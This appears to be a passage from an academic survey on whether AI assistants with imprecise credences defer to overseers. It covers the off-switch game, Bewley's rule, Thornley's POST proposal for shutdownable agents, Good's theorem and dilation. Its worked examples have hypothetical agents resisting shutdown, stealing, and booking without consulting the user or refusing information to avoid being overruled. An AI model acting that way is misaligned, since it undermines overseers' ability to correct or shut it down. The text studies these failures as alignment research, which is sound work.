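Two agents can have the same set of utility functions for different reasons. Suppose the assistant sees Alice pay extra for a quiet seat, which is four times as likely if her objective is comfort as if it is not. Its range for p, the probability that her objective is comfort, moves from 0.3–0.8 to 0.63–0.94, and every distribution in its set now favours the suite. The options were incomparable before because the assistant did not know a fixed fact about Alice, and evidence about that fact made them comparable.

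Now suppose that Alice cares about both comfort and savings but has no fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other. The same functions describe her preferences, but no single function is the right one, so her purchases can't reveal which one is. The assistant could know her preferences perfectly and still be unable to rank the suite and the hostel for her.

This changes what the assistant gains by consulting her. If the assistant is ignorant of which room is better, her answer is evidence about that, but if she is undecided, her answer is a decision that could have gone the other way. The assistant may still have good reason to leave the choice to her, because it's her holiday, but the argument from the off-switch game relies on her answer being evidence.

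In reply to Neth's suggestion that AIs should sometimes use sets of probabilities, Benavoli and colleagues argue that a machine with a single precise prior can learn that a person's preferences are incomplete. In their example, a person scores options on two hidden utility functions. One option scores 9.1 and 8.88, and another scores 9.47 and 3.05. When offered these two, she keeps both, because each scores higher on one function. A third option scores 7.25 and 1.79, and she rejects it in favour of the second, which scores higher on both. From 100 choices of this kind, the machine recovered both functions, up to changes that preserve how each function ranks the options.

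The example shows that incomplete preferences can be learned, but it answers only part of Neth's point. The machine still needed a prior over pairs of utility functions, and it may have no more reason to adopt one precise prior over pairs than over single functions.

### Bewley's rule

In the two-prior hotel example with a consultation cost of 10, maximality permits the assistant to book, hand over to Alice or do nothing, so it allows deference but doesn't require it. An assistant that picked among the three options with equal probability would ignore Alice two times out of three.

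The economist Truman Bewley proposed a less haphazard answer in 1986. One option is the default, d, and the agent leaves it for another option f only if

E_P[f] > E_P[d] for every P in K.

If handing over is the default, the assistant waits for Alice, because booking is better only under the optimistic prior and doing nothing is better only under the pessimistic one. If booking is the default, the assistant books, because handing over is worse by 2 under the optimistic prior.

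| Default | At c = 10 | Hands over if the cost is |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over | Hands over | at most 18 |
| Book | Books | below 8 |
| Do nothing | Does nothing | below 8 |

So at any cost from 8 to 18, three assistants with identical beliefs and the same decision rule do three different things. An assistant that gave the two priors equal weight would hand over at any cost below 13, whatever its default, because with a single prior the default matters only when options tie exactly.

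The general pattern follows from the expected gain G and expected loss L of acting. Once c exceeds the largest L in the set, acting is better than handing over under every distribution, and once c exceeds the largest G, stopping is. Handing over therefore survives as the default as long as

c ≤ min(max L, max G),

where each maximum is over the distributions in the set. Booking gives way to handing over only if c is below the smallest L, and doing nothing gives way only if c is below the smallest G. Widening the set raises the maximums and lowers the minimums. With every distribution on the range from −40 to 60, an assistant whose default is to consult Alice does so at any cost up to 40, while one whose default is to book never consults her, even for free. (As with minimax regret, the option of tossing a coin lowers the limits of 18 and 40 to 13 and 24.)

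Imprecision therefore makes the agent's default, whether deferring or acting, much more robust than a single prior would.

### Who sets the default

The credal set does not determine which option is the default, so somebody has to choose it, and people with different interests will choose differently. Benavoli and colleagues describe an AI that helps a retailer's employee handle refund claims. The employee can refund a customer immediately, refuse, or ask for the product back and inspect it. When the AI is undecided, it falls back on the status quo, which is whatever the employee would have done without its advice. The customer therefore gets a refund if the employee would have given one immediately, but not if the employee would have refused. The retailer and the customer are unlikely to agree on which of these defaults is neutral.

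Telling an assistant to do nothing when its options are incomparable does not give it a neutral default. If a hotel is holding a room for Alice and will charge her card unless someone cancels by midnight, an assistant that does nothing has in effect booked the room. A self-driving car that stops steering has not kept things as they were. An assistant told to wait for the overseer also needs to know what to do when she can't be reached. A designer who wants deference would do better to specify a procedure, such as sending the overseer a proposal and cancelling the hold if she doesn't reply, than to tell the assistant to preserve the status quo. If the default is the status quo, a hotel can change it by changing its terms, and an assistant can do so by paying a deposit.

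For a single booking, Bewley's rule gives some protection against the assistant replacing the default itself. Changing the default from consulting Alice to booking has the same consequences as booking, which isn't better than consulting her under both priors at a cost of 10, so the assistant keeps the default.

The protection weakens when the assistant considers several decisions together. Suppose that Alice either enjoys expensive hotels but not expensive restaurants, or the reverse. Let the figures for the restaurant be those for the hotel with the two priors swapped, and let each consultation cost 15. Consulting her about the hotel is then worth 3 under the first prior and −7 under the second, while consulting her about the restaurant is worth −7 and 3 respectively. If the assistant considers each decision separately, it keeps its default of consulting her in both. But the two consultations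 together are worth −4 under each prior, while dropping both ideas is worth 0. Both priors therefore favor dropping the ideas without consulting Alice, and they would do so whenever each consultation cost more than 13.

One message about both plans would fix this case, since it would be worth 18 + 8 − 15 = 11 under either prior. But whether the default holds shouldn't depend on how the assistant groups its decisions. A designer can avoid that by making the assistant unable to revise the default. The security then comes from this restriction rather than from the credal set.

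### Forced choices and erratic people

Incomparability can also mislead a machine about the people it learns from. Benavoli and colleagues consider a rational person with two utility functions who must pick one of two options even when each is better by a different function. They assume that she weighs the two functions against each other, with a weight that varies somewhat from one occasion to the next. If x is better than y by Δ₁ on the first function and by Δ₂ on the second, she picks x with a probability of about

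Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ × |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

where t is her average weight on the first function, τ is the standard deviation of that weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For example, suppose one room is better than another by 3 on comfort and worse by 2 on savings. Alice's weight on comfort averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and she picks the more comfortable room whenever the weight is above 0.4, which is about 84% of the time. Her choice reverses only when there is a trade-off, so if the room were better by 3 on comfort and by 2 on savings, she would pick it every time.

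A machine that assumes she has one utility function will treat the other 16% of her choices as mistakes. If it also ignores its own uncertainty about that function, it will never defer to her, because it wouldn't defer to anyone who makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current methods of training language models on forced comparisons are "flawed from the start". Their result doesn't support a conclusion that strong, since a machine that keeps track of its uncertainty may still defer to someone who seems erratic. Their recommendation that people be allowed to answer that they can't compare two options is better supported.

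Alice may answer "can't decide" because she can't tell two nearly identical rooms apart, so the choice matters little. She may also give that answer when each room is much better than the other in some respect, and the choice then matters a great deal. Benavoli and colleagues model these cases separately, but a single "can't decide" button would not distinguish them.

### What "never dominated" leaves open

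Benavoli and colleagues allow for incomparable options by replacing the single payoff in the off-switch game with a list of payoffs, one for each of the person's utility functions. An option is dominated if another is better on every utility function. They also assume that the person keeps her current option unless the new one is better, which amounts to Bewley's rule with her current option as the default. They show that handing the decision over to a rational person is never dominated by acting or by doing nothing.

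This doesn't mean that the machine will defer. Suppose it knows that a new room is better than Alice's current one by 3 on comfort and worse by 2 on savings. Consulting her and doing nothing both give payoffs of 0 and 0, because she keeps her current room if consulted, while switching her room gives 3 and −2. None of the three options is dominated, so the result allows the machine to switch her room without asking. Benavoli and colleagues write that no action is taken when options are incomparable, but that is a choice of default that doesn't follow from dominance. The result also fails if consulting her loses 0.1 on each function, because doing nothing is then better on both.

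A further difficulty arises when the machine is uncertain about Alice's utility functions, a case the result is meant to cover. Suppose the new room is equally likely to be 3 better on comfort and 1 worse on savings, or 1 worse on comfort and 3 better on savings. Either way, Alice finds the rooms incomparable and keeps the one she has, so handing over the decision gains nothing. Switching her room without asking gains an average of 1 on each function. Acting therefore dominates handing over, even though Alice is rational.

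The proof given for this case applies Jensen's inequality to each utility function separately, as if Alice always got the higher of the two values on each. But when she turns down a room that is better on only one function, she gets the lower value on that function. Handing over the decision can also do worse than acting when there are more than two possibilities. With the normal distributions that Benavoli and colleagues use, if the new room's advantages on the two functions are independent, each with a mean and standard deviation of 1, handing over gains about 0.91 on each function, while acting gains 1.

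The machine has a reason to go around Alice because she sticks to her default whenever she is torn between comfort and savings. If she settled every such conflict with the same weighting of the two, the original off-switch theorem would apply to the weighted total. Handing the decision to her would then be at least as good on that total as acting or stopping, so neither could beat it on both comfort and savings.

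### Gaps that training puts there

So far the gaps have come from ignorance or from the preferences of the person the machine serves. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes to build them into the machine. He is responding to a result in *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024), which proves that, under fairly modest conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice to do so.

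An agent that was exactly indifferent to shutdown would leave the button alone, but a slight improvement to either option would break the tie. A lack of preference can survive such a change. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is roughly the agent's run of states and actions up to shutdown. The agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it lacks a preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

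An agent that chose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it would not be reassuring. Thornley answers that a competent agent never faces that choice, because it always gives every possible shutdown time some probability, and its actions only shift probability between those times. He adds the principle that someone who lacks a preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, someone who doesn't mind which flavour of ice cream they get from the spin of a wheel won't bribe the seller to bias it.

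His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a late shutdown more likely.

| Option | If shut down early | If shut down late |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) |

Allowing shutdown yields 1.2 paperclips on average and resisting yields 1.8, so an agent that maximises the expected number resists. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time, and it allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip in each case. Under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility as if it were certain that its actions could not affect when it would be shut down.

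These gaps are harder to close than those of a credal set. In the two-prior example, the assistant can't rank booking (10 and −10) against doing nothing (0 and 0), but a discount worth 11 to Alice would make booking better under both priors. No improvement to a trajectory, however large, makes a POST agent prefer it to one of a different length.

These gaps also have a different source. The training gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length and prevents it from remembering its earlier choices, so it learns to vary its choice at random. The resulting gap would remain even if the agent knew exactly what Alice wanted, so it doesn't reflect uncertainty about her wishes. Nor does it require the agent to care about them, as the paperclip case shows. The gap therefore gives the agent no reason to consult her, and an assistant trained this way might book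 every hotel without asking Alice, even if it would let her switch it off at any moment.

### The price of neutrality

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, test this kind of training in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that postpones its shutdown. They score agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when every possible run length is equally likely. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents score close to the maximum on both.

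Thorstad objects that an agent can do worse without scoring lower on the second measure. In one of his examples, an agent has two steps, or five if it first presses a button, and it can collect both coins only in the longer run. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a neutral one presses it half the time. If the short run yields one coin, the neutral agent averages 1.5 coins instead of 2, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score because it collects as many coins as possible for each run length. If the longer run yielded 100 coins, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of someone who doesn't pay his taxes because he'd be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

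Thornley's 2025 paper contains a similar case and a partial answer. An agent can earn a user $1 by working, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or $2 by stealing, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it survives, it earns another $100. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but the neutral agent steals because stealing earns $1 more whether it is shut down early or survives. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, after which they can retrain it to avoid theft. This reply is reasonable if the first theft is small.

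He also limits the loss by counting only a deliberate shutdown signal as the end of a trajectory. A neutral robot can still wait for a gap in the traffic, since being run over isn't a shutdown in this sense. It can also invest, giving up $1 now for $3 later. But it won't give up anything to postpone the signal. That is a fault in Thorstad's grid world, where the button is harmless and the extra coins are valuable. In other settings, though, much of the proposal's purpose is to prevent an agent from postponing its own shutdown to get more done.

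Thorstad's larger objection is that the problem may not require a remedy with such serious drawbacks. He argues that catastrophic risk depends on whether an agent would resist shutdown after people had asked it to stop, when carrying on would be catastrophic. Thornley's theorems concern an agent that has received no such request. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that receives an urgent request should become more confident that carrying on would be disastrous, and if it cares about people's wishes, it will also count defying them as a loss.

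That restores the argument of the off-switch game, which still depends on an agent that wants to serve people. Thorstad thinks those who expect agents to lack even this much concern should defend the assumption. Thornley's proposal is insurance in case they do lack it, so its appeal depends on how likely one thinks that is, which the theorems don't settle.

Benavoli and colleagues design an agent's preferences to depend on the request. If Alice says "shut down", the agent earns a bonus for shutting down, and if she says "carry on", it earns the bonus for continuing. The bonus has to outweigh anything the agent could gain from its task. A bonus of 60 is enough for one task worth up to 50, but not for three such tasks, which could be worth 150. Since no finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks, Benavoli and colleagues give the instruction absolute priority and use the value of the task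 only to break ties between options that comply equally well.

These preferences are complete, so the agent needs no default. However, absolute priority is hard to apply under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing could never drive a car, because every journey risks a fatal accident. They consider shutdown more manageable, because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects. But an agent that is not certain its off-switch works would give up any amount of useful work for a slightly better chance of complying. Alice's assistant might spend the whole day testing its connection to the switch and never look for a hotel.

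## Asking the overseer when answers can widen uncertainty

When an assistant's credal set leaves two options unranked, an obvious remedy is to ask Alice a question that might settle which is better. An agent with a single prior never expects to do worse by asking, provided that asking takes no time or resources, but an agent with a credal set isn't guaranteed this. If it follows the worst-case rule, it may even give something up to avoid hearing her answer, although it would also give something up to have her make the decision.

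### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard result in 1967, and Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage had earlier versions of it. An agent must choose one of several actions and can first learn, without any loss of utility, which of several possible answers to a question is true. Good proved that learning the answer first has at least as high an expected utility as choosing at once, and a higher one if some answer would lead the agent to a better action.

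For the proof, let f(a, e) be the probability of answer e multiplied by the expected utility of action a given e. An agent that chooses at once takes the same action whatever the answer would have been, so the best it can do is

max over a of Σₑ f(a, e).

An agent that asks first can take a different action after each answer, which is worth

Σₑ max over a of f(a, e).

For each answer the overseer might give, the best action given that answer does at least as well as the action that is best without asking. Averaged over the answers, the expected value of asking first is therefore at least as high as that of acting without asking. This is an instance of the general fact that an average of maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares the agent that asks to a government that can set a separate tax regime for each American state. Such a government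 can do at least as well as one limited to a single national regime, since it could always pick the same regime everywhere.

Bradley and Steele illustrate the theorem with two urns. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. You can bet on black, gaining 3 if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white. Betting straight away is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If you first learn which urn was chosen, you bet on X and decline on Y, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If X instead holds eight black marbles and two white, and Y the reverse, the bet is worth 2.2 given X and −0.2 given Y. Learning first is then worth 1.1, still slightly more than betting straight away.

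### What the theorem takes for granted

The agent must maximise expected utility under a single probability function, condition that function on the answer, and be certain beforehand that it will do both. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that without this certainty, rationality can require an agent to turn down free and relevant information.

Suppose you think there is a probability η that you will mix up the urns once you hear which one it is, and so bet on Y and decline on X. With the first pair of urns, a mix-up is worth −0.5, so learning is worth 1.5 − 2η, and you do better to bet at once when η is above 25%. With the second pair, learning is worth 1.1 − 1.2η, and the threshold is about 8%. The less you expect an answer to help, the smaller the chance of a mix-up needed to make betting at once the better choice. This fits Neth's point that, for an AI, any chance of failing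 to condition properly leads to some situation in which it should refuse to learn.

Information is free in Good's sense if getting it doesn't change the available actions or their payoffs. Learning who killed Mr Ratchett before you decide whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* isn't free, because it spoils the book. An assistant's question may not be free either, because proposing something to Alice can change what she wants.

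Finally, exactly one of the possible answers must be true, and the agent must learn which. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows the direction down to the true number and its two neighbours, but you can't tell which three numbers these are. If the hand points to 53, the three are 52, 53 and 54, and two of them are even. Two bets are on sale for 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the number is odd, the other if it is even. Without looking, you would buy neither. After a glance, you give a probability of two thirds to the wrong kind of number and buy the losing bet, so looking is certain to lose you 60 cents.

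Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute this account of what a glance tells you, but their practical advice is useful for thinking about overseers. They recommend making your act depend on the answer to a question, and looking only when looking is a way to do that, rather than following the rule "look before you leap". For example, a friend with sharper eyes who placed the right bet for you would gain you 40 cents.

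### Dilation

A credal set violates Good's first premise. Good raised this worry in 1974 and credited it to Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld.

Suppose instead that each urn still holds ten marbles, and ten of the twenty are black, but you have no idea how the colours are divided between the urns. Every distribution in your credal set gives black a probability of 0.5, because the coin is fair and half the marbles are black, so the bet is worth exactly 1. Now someone tells you that the coin picked X. X could hold only black marbles, only white ones or any mixture, so your credence in black widens from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the bet is now worth anything from −1 to 3. Learning that the coin picked Y would have the same effect.

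Philosophers and statisticians call this dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, define it for an event E and a question with possible answers H. The question dilates E if, for every H,

low P(E | H) < low P(E) ≤ high P(E) < high P(E | H),

where "low" and "high" are the lowest and highest probabilities in the set. They also prove when it happens. For each answer, the distributions that end up giving E close to its lowest probability must treat the answer as evidence against E, and those that end up close to the highest must treat it as evidence for E. Dilation therefore requires disagreement within the set about which way the answer points. A plain "yes" from Alice can't dilate the assistant's credence that she wants the room if every distribution counts a "yes" in favour.

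An agent that uses the worst-case rule and thinks ahead will foresee that dilation reduces the bet's lower expectation to −1 after either answer. Declining is worth 0, so it will decline once it has learned the answer. Learning first is therefore worth 0, while betting at once is worth 1, so the agent will give up any amount up to 1 to avoid learning which urn the coin picked.

### Answers the assistant can't interpret

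The same thing can happen between Alice and her assistant. Suppose she has stayed at two hotels, the Grand and the Park, and the assistant knows that she loved one and hated the other, but not which. It is considering booking a new hotel, which is worth 3 if she would welcome the booking and −1 if she wouldn't. When the assistant asks what she thinks of the new hotel, she will reply either "It's just like the Grand" or "It's just like the Park". Every distribution in the assistant's set makes the two replies equally likely, whichever hotel she loved.

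Let θ be the probability that Alice loved the Grand, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Before she replies, the probability that she would welcome the booking is 0.5θ + 0.5(1 − θ) = 0.5. If she mentions the Grand, it becomes θ, and if she mentions the Park, it becomes 1 − θ. Either way, her truthful answer leaves the assistant with a probability that could be anything from 0 to 1, where before it was exactly 0.5.

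If the assistant hands over the decision instead, Alice books the room when she would welcome it and turns it down when she wouldn't. That is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, whatever θ is.

| What a worst-case assistant does | Value under every distribution |
|---|---|
| Book without asking | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Ask, then decide for itself | 0 |
| Hand over | 1.5 |

This assistant would give up as much as 0.5 to hand over the decision, and as much as 1 to avoid asking. If Alice were about to volunteer her comparison, the assistant would accept a loss to book before her message arrived. In Ahmed and Salow's terms, the booking depends on whether she wants the room if the assistant hands over the decision, but on how the assistant interprets her reply if it asks.

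All six decision rules, even interval dominance, agree about handing over here, because each option has a single value before any reply. But they disagree about asking. The Hurwicz rule makes the assistant avoid the question only if α, the weight on the worst case, is above 0.75, because only then does it decline the room after either reply. If the assistant can't choose by coin toss, minimax regret books the room after either reply, because wrongly booking falls short of the best option by at most 1, while wrongly declining can fall short by 3. An assistant using minimax regret therefore loses nothing by asking.

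Dilation is not always harmful, either. Once the assistant has a reply, booking is worth between −1 and 3 because θ runs from 0 to 1. If θ runs only from 0.3 to 0.7, booking is worth between 0.2 and 1.8, and the worst-case assistant books regardless of what Alice says. As soon as the range extends below 0.25, the break-even point, the value of asking drops from 1 to 0.

A worst-case assistant may avoid asking even without dilation. Suppose Alice's replies are either warm or cool, with equal probability, and the assistant is unsure how much to read into them. On one distribution, she would welcome the room with probability 0.6 after a warm reply and 0.4 after a cool one. On another, a warm reply means she certainly would and a cool one means she certainly wouldn't. Warmth is a good sign under both. The assistant books after a warm reply but not after a cool one, when booking is worth between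 −1 and 0.6. Asking is then worth 0.7 under the first distribution and 1.5 under the second, so only 0.7 is guaranteed. Booking without asking is worth 1 under both, so the assistant prefers it by a margin of 0.3. Handing over is still worth 1.5 under both, because Alice doesn't have to interpret her own tone.

People naturally disregard a baffling reply. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern argue that someone who represents uncertainty as a set of probabilities can sometimes do better by ignoring even relevant information, and that doing so avoids dilation. An assistant that ignored Alice's comparison would keep its credence at 0.5 and book. However, it would then use generalised conditioning for some answers and not others, and its designer would need a way to tell them apart.

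Pedersen and Wheeler offer a narrower remedy. They call dilation improper when the model fails to represent something the agent knows about how the events are related. An assistant whose model left out Alice's old five-star review of the Grand would have this problem, and adding the review would fix it. If the assistant knows nothing about which hotel she loved, the dilation is proper and the model needs no correction.

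### Why a unanimous committee can refuse to learn

Good's theorem applies to single priors, and each distribution in the worst-case agent's set is a single prior. If learning is worthwhile under every one of them, how can the agent refuse it?

Bradley and Steele answer with a committee of two. Mrs Black is sure that the black marbles are all in X, and Mr White is sure that they are all in Y. If either could make the later choice alone, that member would value learning which urn it is at 1.5. But once the committee learns this, one member will always expect the bet to lose, and a committee that follows the worst-case rule will then decline it. Both members know this, so they value learning at 0 and vote to bet at once.

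This way of reasoning, which works backwards from what one will later do, goes by the name of sophisticated choice. Bradley and Steele's model for it is Odysseus, who would most like to sail past the sirens untied and stay on board. He knows that if he is untied he will jump, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. (An agent able to hold itself to an earlier plan, which philosophers call resolute, wouldn't need the rope.)

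The committee example also shows why handing the decision to Alice avoids the problem. One member thinks she loved the Grand and another thinks she loved the Park, and each would be happy to ask her if the other had no say afterwards. If Alice decides, neither member has a say, and each expects her to do exactly what that member would have done after hearing her answer. They can therefore agree to let her decide without agreeing on anything else about her taste.

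### Permission to stay ignorant

Under maximality, the agent may either bet or decline after either answer, so Bradley and Steele give learning a set of values for each committee member. For Mrs Black, hearing "X" leads to 3 or 0 and hearing "Y" leads to −1 or 0, so learning is worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on what the committee does. Paying δ not to learn is worth 1 − δ. They exclude an option only if, for every member, its highest value is below the lowest value of some alternative. This test excludes neither option here, so the agent may learn or may pay not to.

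They prove that learning free evidence always passes. Whatever the answer, maximality permits the action with the highest expected utility under any given member of the credal set. So one of the possible values of learning, calculated with that member, is the value it would have if the agent chose by that member alone. By Good's theorem, this is at least the value of not learning, so not learning can never rule out learning. The same holds for E-admissibility.

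This guarantee is modest, since in the urn case maximality permits an agent to pay as much as 1.5 to stay ignorant, more than the worst-case agent would pay. Bradley and Steele nevertheless think that no plausible rule for imprecise credences does better. A rule that keeps a complete ranking has to give up independence, and they show how a preference reversal that violates independence leads an agent to pay to avoid information.

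Bradley's earlier example with a die and a coin shows how this happens. Before the roll, the worst-case rule selects option c, which guarantees an expectation of £3, but after an odd roll it would select d. An agent that waits for the roll will therefore end up following d, which guarantees an expectation of only £1 as judged before the roll. The agent would pay up to £2 to choose before seeing the die, although the die reveals nothing about the coin.

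Bradley and Steele describe the difficulty as a conflict between three claims: it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, imprecise credences can be rational, and every plausible decision rule for imprecise credences sometimes permits such payments. They keep the second and third claims and weaken the first so that it forbids only rules under which refusing evidence is the *only* permitted option. This may satisfy someone who wants to know whether imprecise credences are coherent, but it helps a designer much less, because the assistant is still permitted to book before Alice can reply.

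In 2008, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld presented a case much like the urns, along with one like the detective novel, in which ignorance is valuable in itself. Pedersen and Wheeler report that Seidenfeld responds by rejecting the worst-case rule and keeping dilation.

In a 1996 work that Neth cites, Kadane and his colleagues also discussed a failure of Good's theorem that needs only one prior. Pedersen and Wheeler describe an example of this kind from Lester Dubins, which can be pictured as a coin toss between two lotteries over the positive whole numbers. The first lottery gives 1 a probability of a half, 2 a quarter, and so on. The second treats all numbers alike, so each has a probability of 0. You now think the two lotteries equally likely, but whatever number comes up, you will be certain that it came from the first. A bet that gains 3 if it was the second lottery and loses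 1 if it was the first is worth 1 to you today, but you know you will refuse it once you see the number, so you would pay up to 1 not to look. The example depends on dropping countable additivity, the standard axiom that lets you add up the probabilities of infinitely many separate outcomes.

### Neth's argument, step by step

Neth argues that AIs with imprecise credences might not defer, starting from the idea that a machine in the off-switch game defers to learn what people want. This is plainly right for an assistant that asks and then decides for itself, since all it gains from the answer is information. But if the assistant hands the decision to the overseer, deferring can be justified without appealing to learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof compares max(U, 0) with U and with 0 for each value of U, and the assistant never has to update its beliefs or make a second choice.

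Neth also points out that Good's theorem guarantees the value of learning only for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to condition on what they learn. Neth's argument from unreliable updating again applies to asking Alice but not to handing her the decision, because an assistant that expects to update badly can still benefit from a decision she makes.

The third step, that agents with imprecise credences sometimes avoid free information, is true. The worst-case rule can require them to avoid it, while maximality and E-admissibility only permit them to.

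Neth also needs a reason to think that anyone would build such agents. A referee suggested not building them if they are risky. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to ambiguity and might want AIs that share this attitude, so not building them would be a real loss.

Imprecise credences therefore remove the guarantee that an assistant will *ask*, but this doesn't show that they remove the guarantee that it will hand over a single decision, with no penalty for doing so, to someone who knows what she wants. Neth comes close to this distinction in a footnote. If Alice's verdict takes effect automatically, an assistant might refuse to defer because her signal could be misleading. If it doesn't, the assistant might refuse because the information has negative value to it, and only this second refusal has to do with imprecise credences.

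But Neth's worry applies again when a second decision follows the first. Suppose that after the hotel, the assistant must choose a restaurant without consulting Alice. The restaurant is also worth 3 if she would welcome it and −1 if not. The assistant knows that she would welcome the restaurant either exactly when she would welcome the hotel or exactly when she wouldn't, but it has no idea which.

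Before the assistant hears from Alice, each booking is worth 1, so making both without her is worth 2. If it hands over the hotel decision, that decision is worth 1.5, but her verdict dilates its credence about the restaurant, which it then won't book. The total is only 1.5, so the worst-case assistant makes both bookings without consulting her. An agent with a single prior would hand over the hotel decision, because by Good's theorem her verdict can't lower the value of the restaurant decision, and the total would be at least 2.5. The problem goes away if Alice can decide about both bookings, because handing over both is worth 3.

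Whether an assistant is asking or handing over the decision depends on who has to interpret the answer. If Alice taps a button that sends the booking to the hotel, the assistant has handed the decision to her. If she types "looks a bit like the Grand, go for it if you think so", the assistant still has to work out what she wants and then choose, so it is asking, regardless of what its designers call the feature.

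### Trusting a better-informed self

One way to defend imprecise credences is to look at how present beliefs fit with future ones. An inquiry is unreflective if, roughly, the way the agent will revise its beliefs doesn't fit with its current beliefs. The urn case is unreflective because your credence is exactly 0.5 and you know it will soon become the whole interval from 0 to 1. In an unreflective inquiry, norms that judge each choice by the agent's current beliefs can make it irrational to gather free evidence. A norm that governs choices across time could still recommend gathering it. This defense preserves the value of evidence by changing the theory of choice, so it doesn't help an agent that applies the worst-case rule afresh at each step.

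Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, asks whether an agent with imprecise credences regards its better-informed self as an expert, setting aside choice over time. The simplest test would be whether you adopt the expert's range of probabilities for an event when you know it. Roger White showed that this test conflicts with dilation. You know that your range for black will be 0 to 1 after you hear about the urn, so the test requires it to be 0 to 1 already, even though you know the coin is fair and half the marbles are black.

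Molinari therefore uses a different test. A gamble is desirable for an agent if it has a positive expected value under every distribution in the agent's set. You have Strong Total Trust in an expert if, supposing the expert finds a gamble desirable, you find it desirable too. Weak Total Trust requires only that, under the same supposition, you don't find the opposite side of the gamble desirable.

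Molinari proves that agents with imprecise credences always have Strong Total Trust in the selves they would become by learning the answer to a question, assuming that no distribution in the set rules out any possibility. Given any answer after which the informed self would find a gamble desirable, the gamble has a positive expected value under every distribution. The average of these values across all such answers, weighted by the answers' probabilities, is therefore also positive under every distribution. So the uninformed agent also wants the gamble, on the supposition that one of those answers is true.

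Strong Total Trust is equivalent to a condition on choices that comes close to handing the decision to the expert. In this condition, there is a default option and one alternative, and a black box contains the alternative if the expert definitely prefers it and the default otherwise. If you have Strong Total Trust in the expert, and the expert might prefer the alternative, you would rather have the box than the default.

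This result is trivial for the urns, though, because after either answer your informed self has no definite preference between betting and declining, so a box that defaults to the bet always contains the bet. The worst-case agent gets into trouble because it declines the bet without definitely preferring to, and Strong Total Trust does not constrain what an agent does when it lacks a preference. Molinari notes that supporters of the worst-case rule may reject this notion of desirability, but thinks there are independent reasons to reject the rule.

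The black box suggests a repair for assistants that ask. The assistant's default is whatever it would have done without an answer, and it switches only when the answer makes another option better under every distribution. Under each distribution, it then does either what it would have done anyway or something better, so it never expects to lose by asking. This is Bewley's rule with a default fixed before the question, and the argument works for any number of options. In the hotel case, the assistant books after either reply, so it no longer has a reason to avoid the question. But it has no reason to ask either, and it may book a room that, under some of its distributions, Alice is certain to hate after the reply is taken into account.

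Molinari's principles can also apply to Alice. If she knows her own preferences, she accepts a room only when it is good for her, so under every distribution in the assistant's set, a room she accepts is a good one. The assistant then has Strong Total Trust in her and would rather book subject to her overruling it than book outright. Unlike Dorst and colleagues' account, Molinari's allows Alice's credences to be imprecise, perhaps because she can't tell how noisy the street will be. If she has no definite preference, the default stands, so the assistant values her right to overrule it, which gives her less control than leaving the whole decision to her would.

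The equivalence with the black box holds only for choices between two options. The proof that agents trust their informed selves doesn't extend to Alice, because it requires an expert who started with the agent's own credal set and then learned more.

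## Plans that a later self will not carry out

An assistant that avoids a question because it knows how it would react to the answer is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it makes a plan that its later self, following the same decision rule, will not carry out. This matters to an overseer because an AI could honestly plan today to accept a correction and then refuse it tomorrow.

### Seidenfeld's coin toss

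Teddy Seidenfeld used a short sequence of choices to show how the worst-case rule leads to plans that a later self will not carry out. The sequence includes the earlier coin toss between two opposite bets, which pays 1 on heads if an event happens and 1 on tails if it doesn't. The agent's credence in the event again runs from 0.25 to 0.75, but this mixed option is worth 0.5 under every distribution.

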